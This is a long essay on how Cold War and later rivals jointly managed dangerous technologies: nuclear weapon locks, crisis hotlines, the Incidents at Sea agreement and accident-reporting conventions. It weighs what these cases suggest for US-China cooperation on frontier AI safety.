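# How rival powers have jointly managed dangerous technology, and whether it could work for frontier AI

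## What joint management by rivals means, and which cases count

Rival states jointly manage a dangerous technology when they agree to limit, monitor or make safer one that each of them has mastered. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union made several such agreements, on nuclear accidents, nuclear tests and crewed spaceflight, while continuing to arm against each other. The main chemical-producing countries later did something comparable for the gases that destroy the ozone layer. In the past decade, researchers have studied this history for guidance on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The two leading powers in frontier AI are the United States and China.

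One early step came on 19 December 1962, some seven weeks after the Cuban missile crisis. John McNaughton, general counsel of the US Defense Department, told an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan how American forces kept nuclear weapons from going off without authorisation. The Michigan Daily (1962), the student newspaper, reported the speech the next morning. McNaughton distinguished administrative safeguards, which he summed up as "you may not", from physical ones, which he summed up as "you can not". The administrative safeguards included a rule that at least two responsible people had to be present whenever anyone handled a weapon.

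The main physical safeguard then on order was a coded lock, now called a permissive action link (PAL). Six months earlier, President Kennedy had approved it for every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether US or allied troops held the weapon (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). McNaughton discussed the locks in public, though governments usually hide such things from an enemy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has studied how nuclear powers pass safety technology to one another, finds that Washington hoped Moscow would copy them. Washington had reason to want this, since a Soviet missile launched by a rogue officer would have killed as many Americans as one launched on orders.

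### What the definition leaves out

Cooperation among allies is different, and the same front page carried an example. Kennedy was in Nassau that week with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, trying to settle a quarrel over Skybolt, an air-launched missile that Britain had counted on and Washington meant to cancel. One proposed remedy was for the United States to supply Britain with Polaris missiles instead. As an ally, Britain could hope to receive the weapon itself, while the most anyone considered giving Moscow was an idea for a lock.

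Export controls are not joint management, because one state withholds a technology without needing its rival's consent. American limits on sales of advanced chips to China are one example. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, say the explicit purpose of these limits is to protect an American advantage in AI. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export rules for arms and sensitive goods, is a closer case because Russia belongs to it. But its members discuss what they sell to others, and each remains free to build what it likes at home. The group also decides by consensus, and Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, record accusations that Russia has used this to block updates to the control lists.

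Treaties that only cap numbers are harder to separate from joint management, because rivals agree to them too. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow cut the number of long-range nuclear weapons and came with inspections, satellite monitoring and data exchanges. But a warhead that START permits is no safer and no less powerful than it was before. Joint management, in the narrower sense used here, concerns what a technology can do, how it fails and who finds out when it does. A limit on nuclear testing counts and a cap on launchers does not, because only the testing limit restricts what a state can learn to build. The boundary is a little artificial, since the two sides checked START with methods similar to those they used elsewhere. Those methods proved more fragile than the caps. As Wasil and colleagues recount, Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its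 part in the last START treaty in February 2023. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but without inspections neither could easily confirm that the other did.

### What rivals stand to gain and lose

Most of the technologies in question are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A laser enrichment plant that makes uranium fuel for power stations, for example, could with further processing make material for a bomb. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* describes the choice the US government faced when GE Hitachi wanted to build such a plant. If the government granted a licence, a profitable plant might encourage other states to try the same method, and the company would have to guard classified details for decades. If it refused, Silex Systems, which owned the process, might take the technology to another country.

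Leakage occurs when a rival gains militarily or commercially valuable knowledge as a side effect of cooperation. For example, an engineer who explains how a lock stops a bomb from firing may have to reveal something about how the bomb fires. Bucknall and colleagues note that early American locks were simple enough for the United States to describe the basic design without giving away sensitive weapons information.

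Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. At the Michigan symposium, William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, used the standard example of the day, underground nuclear tests. Instruments could not always detect a test or identify what they had detected, so American negotiators in Geneva kept asking for on-site inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors revealed the work.

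Verification is hard to do without leaking information, because an inspector who can see enough to detect cheating can usually see other things too. The United States rejected one proposed method of checking compliance with the biological weapons treaty for fear of exposing proprietary information. Technical limits on what inspectors can see sometimes reduce the problem. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, the parties agreed in advance which sensors the aircraft could carry and how sharp the pictures could be. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft before take-off or insist on supplying its own.

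Relative gains are what one side gains compared with its rival, rather than in absolute terms. The economist Kenneth Boulding illustrated the idea in Ann Arbor the evening before McNaughton spoke. The Michigan Daily (1962) reported that he compared the arms race to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's story, who runs as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Each side spends more every year, but the relative size of their forces, which is what counts, does not change.

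A nuclear accident can hurt both rivals, so both gain if there are fewer accidents. But each also has reason to fear that the other will learn more than it teaches, cheat, or use the arrangement to pull ahead. The political scientist Joseph Grieco concluded in 1988, in a passage that Lieshout quotes, that a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it believes its partners are gaining relatively more, even when it would itself gain a great deal.

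The reasoning fits in a line of algebra. Let V be what a state gains from an arrangement, W what its rival gains, and k how much the state minds falling behind. The arrangement is then worth

U = V − k(W − V).

Suppose an exchange of safety devices is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to the Soviet Union, whose devices were worse. If Washington cares only about its own safety (k = 0), it values the exchange at 3. If k is 1, it values the exchange at 1. If k is above 1.5, the value is negative, and Washington refuses a deal that would have made Americans safer.

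With accidents, though, V and W are not independent, and I think this is the main reason the algebra is less discouraging than it looks. Washington wanted Soviet weapons locked because they pointed at the United States, so much of what made the Soviets safer made Americans safer too. Leaked weapons knowledge, by contrast, adds to W and nothing to V. Whether an exchange makes sense therefore depends a good deal on how cleanly the safety knowledge can be separated from the weapons knowledge. A sceptic could still answer that a state that trusts its locks will disperse its weapons more widely and keep them on higher alert, so even a pure safety device has some military value.

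Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that the number of rivals also matters. Concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but much less once there are more than two competitors. One reason is that a state that refuses a useful deal with one competitor may fall behind all the others that accept it. On this account, a contest between two superpowers is about the worst setting for cooperation, and the ozone negotiations, which involved many producers, were a more favorable one.

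In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked when states that fear each other still cooperate. The security dilemma is that measures which make one state safer tend to make others less safe. He argued that cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being cheated and gains little by cheating, when both sides gain much by cooperating and lose much by failing to, and when each expects the other to cooperate. These conditions help explain many of the arrangements in the historical cases. Limits on what engineers may show each other reduce the loss from being cheated, and inspection gives each side better grounds for expecting the other to comply.

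### The cases

| Dates | Parties | Technology | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 onwards | Scientists and former officials from East and West, in the Pugwash meetings | Nuclear weapons, later other weapons | Unofficial talks |
| 1962 onwards | United States, Soviet Union, then Russia | Nuclear weapons | Sharing safety devices |
| 1963 onwards | United States and Soviet Union, later other states | Nuclear weapons and reactors | Crisis lines and duties to report accidents |
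| 1972 onwards | United States, Soviet Union, then Russia and others | Crewed spaceflight | Joint engineering |
| 1974 to 1990 | United States, Soviet Union | Underground nuclear tests | Verification by seismic and on-site measurement |
| 1987 onwards | Main producing states, then nearly every state | Ozone-depleting gases | Phase-out with trade rules and payments |
| 1989 onwards | Operators of nuclear plants, East and West | Power reactors | Peer review: operators inspect one another's plants |

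Several of these cases fit the label badly. The main contest over ozone was between American and European producers competing for markets, and their governments were military allies. The danger came from ordinary use of the product, not from accidents or attacks. The case is good evidence on trade advantage and on how to bring in reluctant countries, but it offers little evidence on military secrets.

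Russia after 1991 raises a different problem. The Soviet Union had been an equal, or near enough that both governments acted as if it were, but Russia was short of money and took American funds to keep parts of its space programme and its nuclear security going. Some of what happened in the 1990s was closer to aid than to joint management, and an arrangement that works when one side pays may not work between equals. The motive in the space row also differs from the wish to avert a shared disaster. Bucknall and colleagues cite the International Space Station as a case of rivals pooling money and expertise for something too costly to do alone.

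The parties are not always states. Plant operators inspect one another's reactors, and the scientists at Pugwash did not speak for their governments. The locks began without any agreement. McNaughton presented them among the measures that the United States could take alone.

The United States and China, the pair that matters for AI, also have a long record of nuclear cooperation, but they were far from equal partners. Hecker (2026), a nuclear scientist who once directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and nuclear safety and was eager to learn, while the United States led in all three. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that experts from both countries still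 met unofficially in July 2026, at a centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

### Arguing from these cases to AI

Writers on AI cite this history because they see a similar situation today, with two rivals, a dual-use technology and accidents that might cross borders. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) used the weapon locks to argue that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest, but warned that help with safety must not speed up Chinese AI. It described incident reporting as a safer subject than technical work, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) examined 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past and collected the limits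 of the comparison. Nuclear weapons are one class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology that spreads as software. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the bomb from the start. AI also changes faster and is harder to monitor, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its danger. A nuclear arrangement copied whole, such as an inspection agency, may depend on a feature that AI lacks.

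Hatz nevertheless defends the analogy, arguing that much of its use does not depend on close likeness. Nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and offers warnings. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A plan that froze one country's lead in AI could look much the same to its rival. This defence is sound, but it does not cover the claim people most often want to make, that because rivals once shared a safety device they could share one again. That claim requires the two cases to be alike, at least in how much the device reveals and in who controls the technology.

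Even if the past cases closely resembled frontier AI, the evidence would be thin. Hatz repeats three cautions from earlier authors: history offers no counterfactuals, the nuclear age is a single case, and the surviving record may be biased. We cannot know, for example, how many wars the Cold War would have produced without the hotline. The seven cases in the table do not solve the single-case problem, because five centre on the same superpower contest and four on nuclear weapons, so they are not independent. The table also includes only arrangements that were set up. Proposals that failed early left fewer records, and a reader who ignores them will overestimate how readily rivals agree.

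## Crisis lines and duties to report accidents

Warning a rival reveals less than any other kind of joint management, because a government can announce a missile test without showing anyone the missile. A warning arrangement needs agreement on which events require a message, someone responsible for sending it, a working line, a format the other side will read correctly, and someone at the other end with a duty to act. Between 1963 and 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union set up four such arrangements between themselves and helped create a fifth, open to every state.

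| Agreement | Occasion for a message | Sender and receiver | Form | Duty on the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | An emergency, in the sender's judgment | One head of government to the other | Written text, by teleprinter and later by fax and computer | Deliver it promptly to the head of government |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | An unexplained incident that may involve a nuclear detonation, unknown objects on warning systems, a planned missile launch towards the other side | Government to government | The hotline, if the matter is urgent | None fixed in advance, beyond a general promise to consult |
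| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Ships or aircraft working close together, or a planned exercise that endangers others | Captain to captain, with naval attachés handling complaints | Signal codes, public notices, protests | Keep clear, and answer complaints at a yearly review |
| Early notification convention, 1986 | A nuclear accident whose fallout may cross a border | The state concerned to the states at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A notice, then technical data | The IAEA passes the notice on |
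| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Missile launches at first, later whatever other treaties specified | Centre to centre | Fax, in the sender's language | Translate it and pass it to the agencies concerned |

### Reporting to a nuclear rival

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), in Geneva eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The link was for use "in time of emergency", a phrase they left undefined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline* quotes the American view that it might suit a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. According to the Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, the equipment was a double teleprinter link, not a red telephone, so translators had a text to check. Each government promised to deliver incoming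 messages promptly to its own leader, but not to reply. In the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Washington used the line to explain the movements of its Mediterranean fleet.

In 1971 the two sides agreed to notify each other of certain incidents because they feared that one might mistake an accident for an attack. According to PNND, a network of legislators working on nuclear disarmament, each side had to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized, or other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of "unidentified objects on early warning systems", if a risk of nuclear war arose. The Federation of American Scientists notes that they would use the hotline for situations "requiring prompt clarification". Each side also pledged to maintain whatever safeguards against accidental use it considered necessary, but neither gained the right to check the other's.

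The autumn of 1983 showed that a duty to report accidents can have little effect. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, recount how the Soviet warning system mistakenly detected five American missile launches and one officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. Nothing on the public record suggests that Moscow told Washington, and the episode became public only in the 1990s. Moscow could have argued that a false alarm caught in time created no risk of war. It also had strong reason to hide a faulty warning system from a country whose first strike it feared, and Washington had no way to find out that Moscow had failed to report the incident.

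The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which the IAEA's member states adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor accident, covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", along with fuel plants, waste stores and the isotope power sources on spacecraft. It does not list nuclear weapons. A state must give notice "forthwith" if a radioactive release has crossed a border, or may cross one, and could affect safety in another country. The state that had the accident makes that judgment first and may be tempted to wait, but its neighbours have their own radiation monitors, so it probably couldn't keep the release secret for long.

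Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed that the risk reduction centres of 1987 keep a round-the-clock watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident, and also hold talks on doctrine and forces. The centres became a message service instead, and the State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) states that they have no crisis management role. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite CIA reports that the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters, though some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for shrinking the plan.

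Under the technical annex, both sides would install fax machines of the same make and model, and each would write in its own language. The Soviet Union would buy the equipment from the United States. Each embassy would hand over the keys for the encryption devices. These devices scrambled messages with random data from ordinary floppy disks, so neither side had to expose its military ciphers. The centres opened on 1 April 1988, in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry.

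Staff at both ends still test the line every two hours. They exchanged 1,800 messages in the first year, and later exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START, the last of the START treaties. On 11 September 2001 the United States used the line for a purpose no treaty had foreseen. American forces had gone to high alert and the military link in the Pentagon was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, told Moscow through the centre that the alert "is not directed at Russia".

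Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators could not identify. The scientists had notified the Russian foreign ministry in advance, but for unknown reasons the notice never reached the defence ministry, and Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases". Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. It probably would have had a better chance, since the centre is inside the defence ministry, although somebody there would still have had to tell the radar crews. Two episodes are weak evidence, and Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, is not a neutral judge. She and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have helped prevent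 an accidental war.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft routinely harassed each other, bumping hulls, staging mock attacks and flying low over each other's decks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making passes at the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. Washington had proposed talks that March, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, give three main reasons for the change. Both sides had come to fear that a collision could escalate, Soviet ships and aircraft were now spying on American forces much as the Americans spied on theirs, and relations were improving. A Soviet interpreter said privately that the admirals worried about inexperienced captains far from home.

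Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions kept away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, and the Soviets accepted general rules of conduct on the promise that the navies could return to the question.

Under those rules, a ship near the other side's vessels must stay well clear and must not disrupt a formation or a carrier launching aircraft. Neither side may simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships, light up their bridges or perform aerobatics over them. A surveillance ship may still follow its target if it avoids the risk of collision and does not embarrass or endanger the other ship. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything likely to endanger navigation or flight. A 1973 protocol also banned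 simulated attacks on merchant ships.

Captains who shared no language needed a way to state their intentions, so the navies added a set of signal codes in the first year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* (2009) gives examples from a US Navy instruction. "UY2" means that a ship is preparing missile exercises, and "ZL3" means that it has received a signal but not understood it. With these codes, a commander could tell an exercise from an attack while there was still time to ask the other ship.

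When a captain broke the rules, the other navy documented the breach and could complain through its naval attaché. Serious cases went to a yearly meeting that the two navies hosted in turn. The meetings were confidential, and the Americans had a rubber stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for the papers. The naval historian David Winkler, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023, reports that an American participant remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had violated the agreement and promising to punish him.

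Vice Admiral Weinel, who led the American side at the first review in 1973, told his delegation to show no interest in secrets, to listen as much as they talked, and to allow that the Russians might be right. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that when the airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel falsely told Admiral Alekseyev that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev had apparently expected a search, and he told everyone he met what an honest man Weinel was.

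The reviews continued after détente ended. In the spring of 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of harassing the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea, and its chief considered postponing that year's meeting. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, dissuaded him by arguing that Moscow might call a postponement a breach and that the review was the place to seek redress for such complaints. The Americans went to Moscow and protested by skipping the extravagant outings. In 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American major in East Germany, the defence secretary delayed the review from May to November.

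### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of their agreement. He took the figures from an article by a retired admiral, Eric McVadon, and they are weak evidence that the agreement caused the drop. Redden and Saunders note that incidents had already dropped sharply from late 1968 through 1969, with no agreement in place, and rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 vessels. The size of the decline therefore depends heavily on the baseline year. The American war in Vietnam, which had brought the two fleets close together, also wound down in the same two years, and a Soviet leadership that wanted détente may simply have ordered its captains to avoid incidents.

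The counts may not measure the same thing. A review of Winkler's book, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, mentions over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies combined. At forty a year, the Soviet navy alone would have passed that total in eight years, so either the rate kept falling steeply or the two sources define incidents differently.

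The years of bad relations are more informative, because détente cannot explain restraint that continued after it ended. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. In 1985, with relations at a low point, Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He had earlier said that when the Americans raised a recurring type of harassment at the reviews, it would stop, and that when the Soviets objected to the way American fighters joined up on their bombers, the Americans changed their procedures too.

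After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the Soviet navy interfered with the American and Japanese ships recovering the wreckage. The Americans protested under the agreement, and their Pacific Fleet commander said the harassment ended. This evidence comes from officers who were proud of the agreement, but they describe particular practices changing after particular complaints, which a general improvement in relations would not explain.

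The Soviet navy had its own reasons to protect the agreement. It was the only Soviet service with such a relationship with an American counterpart, which helped it compete for money and influence at home. Later Russian leaders have been less careful. Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, lists several unsafe passes after Russia intervened in Ukraine, including a 2017 intercept in which a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. The two sides were still holding reviews that year.

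### The line to Beijing

The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in January 1998. American negotiators kept the words "incidents at sea" out of its title because they sounded like the Cold War. The agreement set up regular meetings but had no detailed rules of conduct and no signals. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. Military contacts largely stopped for more than a year, although officials held a special meeting in Guam that September under the 1998 agreement.

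Dangerous encounters between US and Chinese forces continued after the two countries improved their rules, which suggests that vague rules were not the problem. In 2014 their defence ministries signed a memorandum that borrowed language on simulated attacks from the US-Soviet agreement, and their navies reaffirmed a shared signal code. The ministries added a section on air encounters in 2015. Redden and Saunders had argued in 2012 that the rules were already adequate and that China sometimes chose not to follow them.

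The dispute is over the exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from a coast and in which the coastal state controls fishing and minerals. The United States, like most governments, holds that foreign forces may operate there freely, including for surveillance. China regards American surveillance there as illegal and hostile. It believes the Americans should prevent collisions by leaving, and that agreeing to a procedure for safe encounters would concede that they may stay. Redden and Saunders add that danger is useful to China because the chance of an accident gives the United States a reason to limit its missions. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, "but we care about national security more".

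The two governments also disagree about whether good political relations must come first. American officials, drawing on their experience with the Soviet navy, think officers can solve practical problems even while relations are bad. Chinese officials think they can't, so cutting contact is a natural way for China to protest, usually over Taiwan.

On 4 February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, saying that the American action had not created the right atmosphere. Washington thought crisis lines were meant for such moments, but Beijing thought that taking the call would imply the shootdown was routine. Xi Jinping agreed to reopen military channels that November, at a summit with President Biden.

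The United States has also withheld contact, as the delayed 1985 review shows, and Congress restricted military cooperation with Russia after it seized Crimea. The difference from China is one of degree. But the Soviet navy gained standing by dealing with the Americans, whereas Redden and Saunders judge that the Chinese navy gains standing at home by confronting them. They thought a larger Chinese fleet operating far from home might come to value restraint within ten to fifteen years, but China was still turning down calls eleven years later.

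### Choices in designing a line

The rule for when a country must send a message matters most when the news would embarrass it. Under the 1971 agreement, an official had to judge whether an incident was serious enough to report, whereas a missile test on the centres' list must be reported without any such judgement. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) treats the 1988 agreement on ballistic missile launches, which uses the centres, as a model of risk reduction that survives extreme political tension. A more ambitious plan for a joint centre to exchange launch data failed because of mistrust and disagreement over missile defence. A clear list misses events its drafters did not foresee, so the centres' rules also let either side send a message that isn't required, as a sign of goodwill.

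Russian officials have revived the old Soviet demand for fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft at sea. Moss thinks radar and GPS have made such limits practical, and that without fixed limits a captain must judge hostile intent in seconds. The US Navy still prefers general rules of conduct. A fixed limit is easier to check than a general rule, but it also lets pilots know exactly how close they may come.

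A message also needs a recipient with the authority to act on it. Norway's 1995 notice went to the wrong ministry. Austin tried to call China's defence minister, but the armed forces are commanded by the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that Xi chairs. An agreement can also fail if it doesn't cover the agencies involved. Pedrozo points out that most of the Chinese harassment of American ships from 2005 to 2009 came from civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not have bound.

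Routine use keeps the equipment and the people ready, so the tests every two hours matter, and a line reserved for emergencies is at a disadvantage. But the centres' traffic came largely from arms control treaties, and Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 removed much of the reason for daily messages.

Politics is harder to keep out of these agreements than the naval example suggests. Confidential meetings between officers protected the Incidents at Sea agreement once it existed, but politics had helped to produce it. Herbert Okun, deputy head of the American delegation, knew there would be a deal when Nixon accepted an invitation to Moscow, because leaders like to have something to sign at summits. Winkler argues that it also mattered later whom the signatories represented. Warner and Gorshkov signed for their heads of government, while the agreements with China bind only defence ministries,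 and the leadership in Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact. He therefore recommended an agreement between the two presidents. The plan for an AI incident channel also came with a summit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced it just before Trump and Xi met in Washington.

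## Sharing nuclear weapon safety devices with a rival

A safety device makes an accident less likely, rather than alerting a rival that something may have gone wrong, but it is harder than a warning to share without leaking sensitive information. Between 1961 and 2007, the United States had to decide how much to share with four nuclear powers. It described the idea of a coded lock to the Soviet Union, gave no locks to China or Pakistan, and worked with Russia on more elaborate safeguards.

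### How a weapon lock works

Late in 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases with members of Congress. On one runway a German pilot sat in an aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, and the only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the plane took off without orders, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

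A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded switch that does the sentry's job of preventing unauthorized use. In the prototype that Agnew described in January 1961, a small receiver sits deep inside the weapon, and a cable connects it to a socket near an access door. Until someone sends the right code through the socket, the receiver keeps the arming circuits open, so the firing unit cannot charge. A thief would have to take the bomb apart and reassemble it to bypass the receiver.

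Some early versions were cruder, including three-digit combination locks that blocked the space where a firing component had to go. The first electromechanical locks for missiles took a four-digit code from a portable box that crews plugged into the weapon. Four digits allow 10,000 codes, so a thief making one attempt every ten seconds could try them all in about 28 hours. Later locks took six digits, then twelve, and allowed only a few attempts. Someone guessing at random would have a one in 200,000 chance of finding a six-digit code in five attempts.

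Designers worried more about thieves who might bypass the code. They had attached the first PALs to the weapon's ordinary circuits, and a skilled technician could wire around them. In 1961 scientists at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, began work on a weapon that would ruin itself if anyone interfered with the lock, and by 1964 they had shown that the approach worked. In later weapons a protective skin surrounds the lock or the whole warhead. Cutting through the skin, or entering too many wrong codes, leaves the weapon useless until the factory rebuilds it.

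The 1962 switch can be explained in one sentence, as a coded switch placed somewhere hard to reach in the arming circuit. Explaining the later system would require an engineer to say where the barrier runs, which parts are destroyed, and why the damaged weapon cannot explode, and much of that is knowledge of how the warhead works.

An environmental sensing device guards mainly against accidents. It keeps a switch open until the weapon has experienced the conditions of real use, which for a missile warhead means violent acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration. Modern American weapons combine this with a second switch that closes only on a coded signal from the operator. Designers calculate that either switch will fail in an accident less than once in a thousand times. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

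10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6,

which meets the official standard of one in a million. A fire could damage both switches at once, so designers also make some parts of the firing circuit deliberately weak. A capacitor that melts early, for example, kills the circuit before the switches can fail.

An accidental fall can look like a bombing run to a weapon's sensors. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two bombs went through all but one of its safety steps on the way down.

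The United States was slow to adopt the locks it had invented. Kennedy noted in the White House memorandum of June 1962 that they would require extra money for the Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces resisted them for years, and about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks in 1981. Officers came to accept the locks partly because a locked weapon is safer to move out of its bunker in a crisis, and an enemy is less likely to destroy it once it has been moved.

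### Telling Moscow about the locks

Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) uses archives and twenty interviews to compare what the United States did for the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia. He argues that a government can share a simple device by describing it, but that a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, which can't be fully written down and which people pass on only by working together. Engineers from the two sides have to spend long periods together and answer questions that security officers haven't cleared in advance. This requires the engineers to trust each other and their governments to trust them.

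In the Soviet case, between 1961 and 1963, describing the basic idea was enough. Ding finds that Americans passed it on through McNaughton's speech in Michigan, a Pugwash meeting of scientists and conversations between officials. They shared no circuits or drawings. The Americans did not ask the Soviets to promise anything, so they had no right to check whether Soviet weapons had locks.

It is harder to establish whether the Soviets acted on the hint. According to Podvig (2025), the early Soviet system relied on orders. The General Staff distributed authorisation codes in advance, and units checked the code in any order they received against them. The weapons had no blocking devices until "much later". Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, recalled that the Americans first approached the Soviets in 1971 and found them uninterested, preferring "people watching people who watched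 still other people".

A month after the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported the findings of Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, and another specialist, Pavlov. They said that electronic locks protected every Soviet long-range weapon, on land and at sea, and that only codes from the leadership could release the weapons. American submarines relied on crew procedures instead. Even so, Blair was unsettled to learn that the main obstacle to a launch during the coup had been a private agreement among three senior commanders to disobey the plotters.

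The Soviet Union acquired the locks Washington had hoped it would at some point in those three decades, but no public evidence connects them to the speech. Soviet leaders, who feared their own officers, had reason enough to invent the locks themselves. The case is good evidence that a state can share a simple safety idea while giving up almost nothing, but weaker evidence that sharing it changed anything.

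### China's requests

Hecker recounts that China asked Agnew for help with permissive action links when he became the first Westerner to visit the Lop Nur nuclear test site. (Hecker dates the visit to 1980 in one passage and 1982 in another.) Agnew, who was no longer director of Los Alamos, went as a private citizen, walked through the tunnels, and brought pieces of rock home for Los Alamos to analyse. He took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials told him the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

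The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a weaker legal obstacle than it sounded. It forbids nuclear powers to hand over nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help non-nuclear states make them. But a lock is not a weapon, and China counts as a nuclear power under the treaty because it tested a bomb in 1964. American law was a firmer obstacle, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts the release of weapon design data to any foreign country. But Congress can amend that law, and an exchange limited to unclassified subjects would not have broken it.

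Ding counts nine American trips to China between 1990 and 1999, during which the Chinese asked for locks again and received none. Hecker writes that the Chinese showed the 1990 delegation the most sensitive parts of their programme, even though they knew that three of its five members worked in foreign intelligence analysis. Yang Fujia, the Shanghai physicist who arranged many of these contacts, advised Hecker in 1994 to come either as a scientist or as an official, but not as both.

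Los Alamos had reason to worry about Chinese warheads. In a paper for the Energy Department that year, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had designed them for reliability and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, which means that an accidental detonation at a single point in the explosive will not produce a significant nuclear yield. They also seemed to contain ordinary explosives instead of insensitive ones, which are much harder to set off by accident. The Americans thought that Russia might already have helped China with locks.

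In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to the headquarters of the Chinese weapons laboratories in Mianyang. His hosts said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer, and they carried out one that same week without telling him. Hecker now cites Hui Zhang, who found that the October test was for a new generation of warheads small enough for one missile to carry several. A test in July 1996 did demonstrate a safety improvement, insensitive explosives. Chinese engineers were improving safety and military performance in the same programme, so an American could not easily have helped with one without helping with the other.

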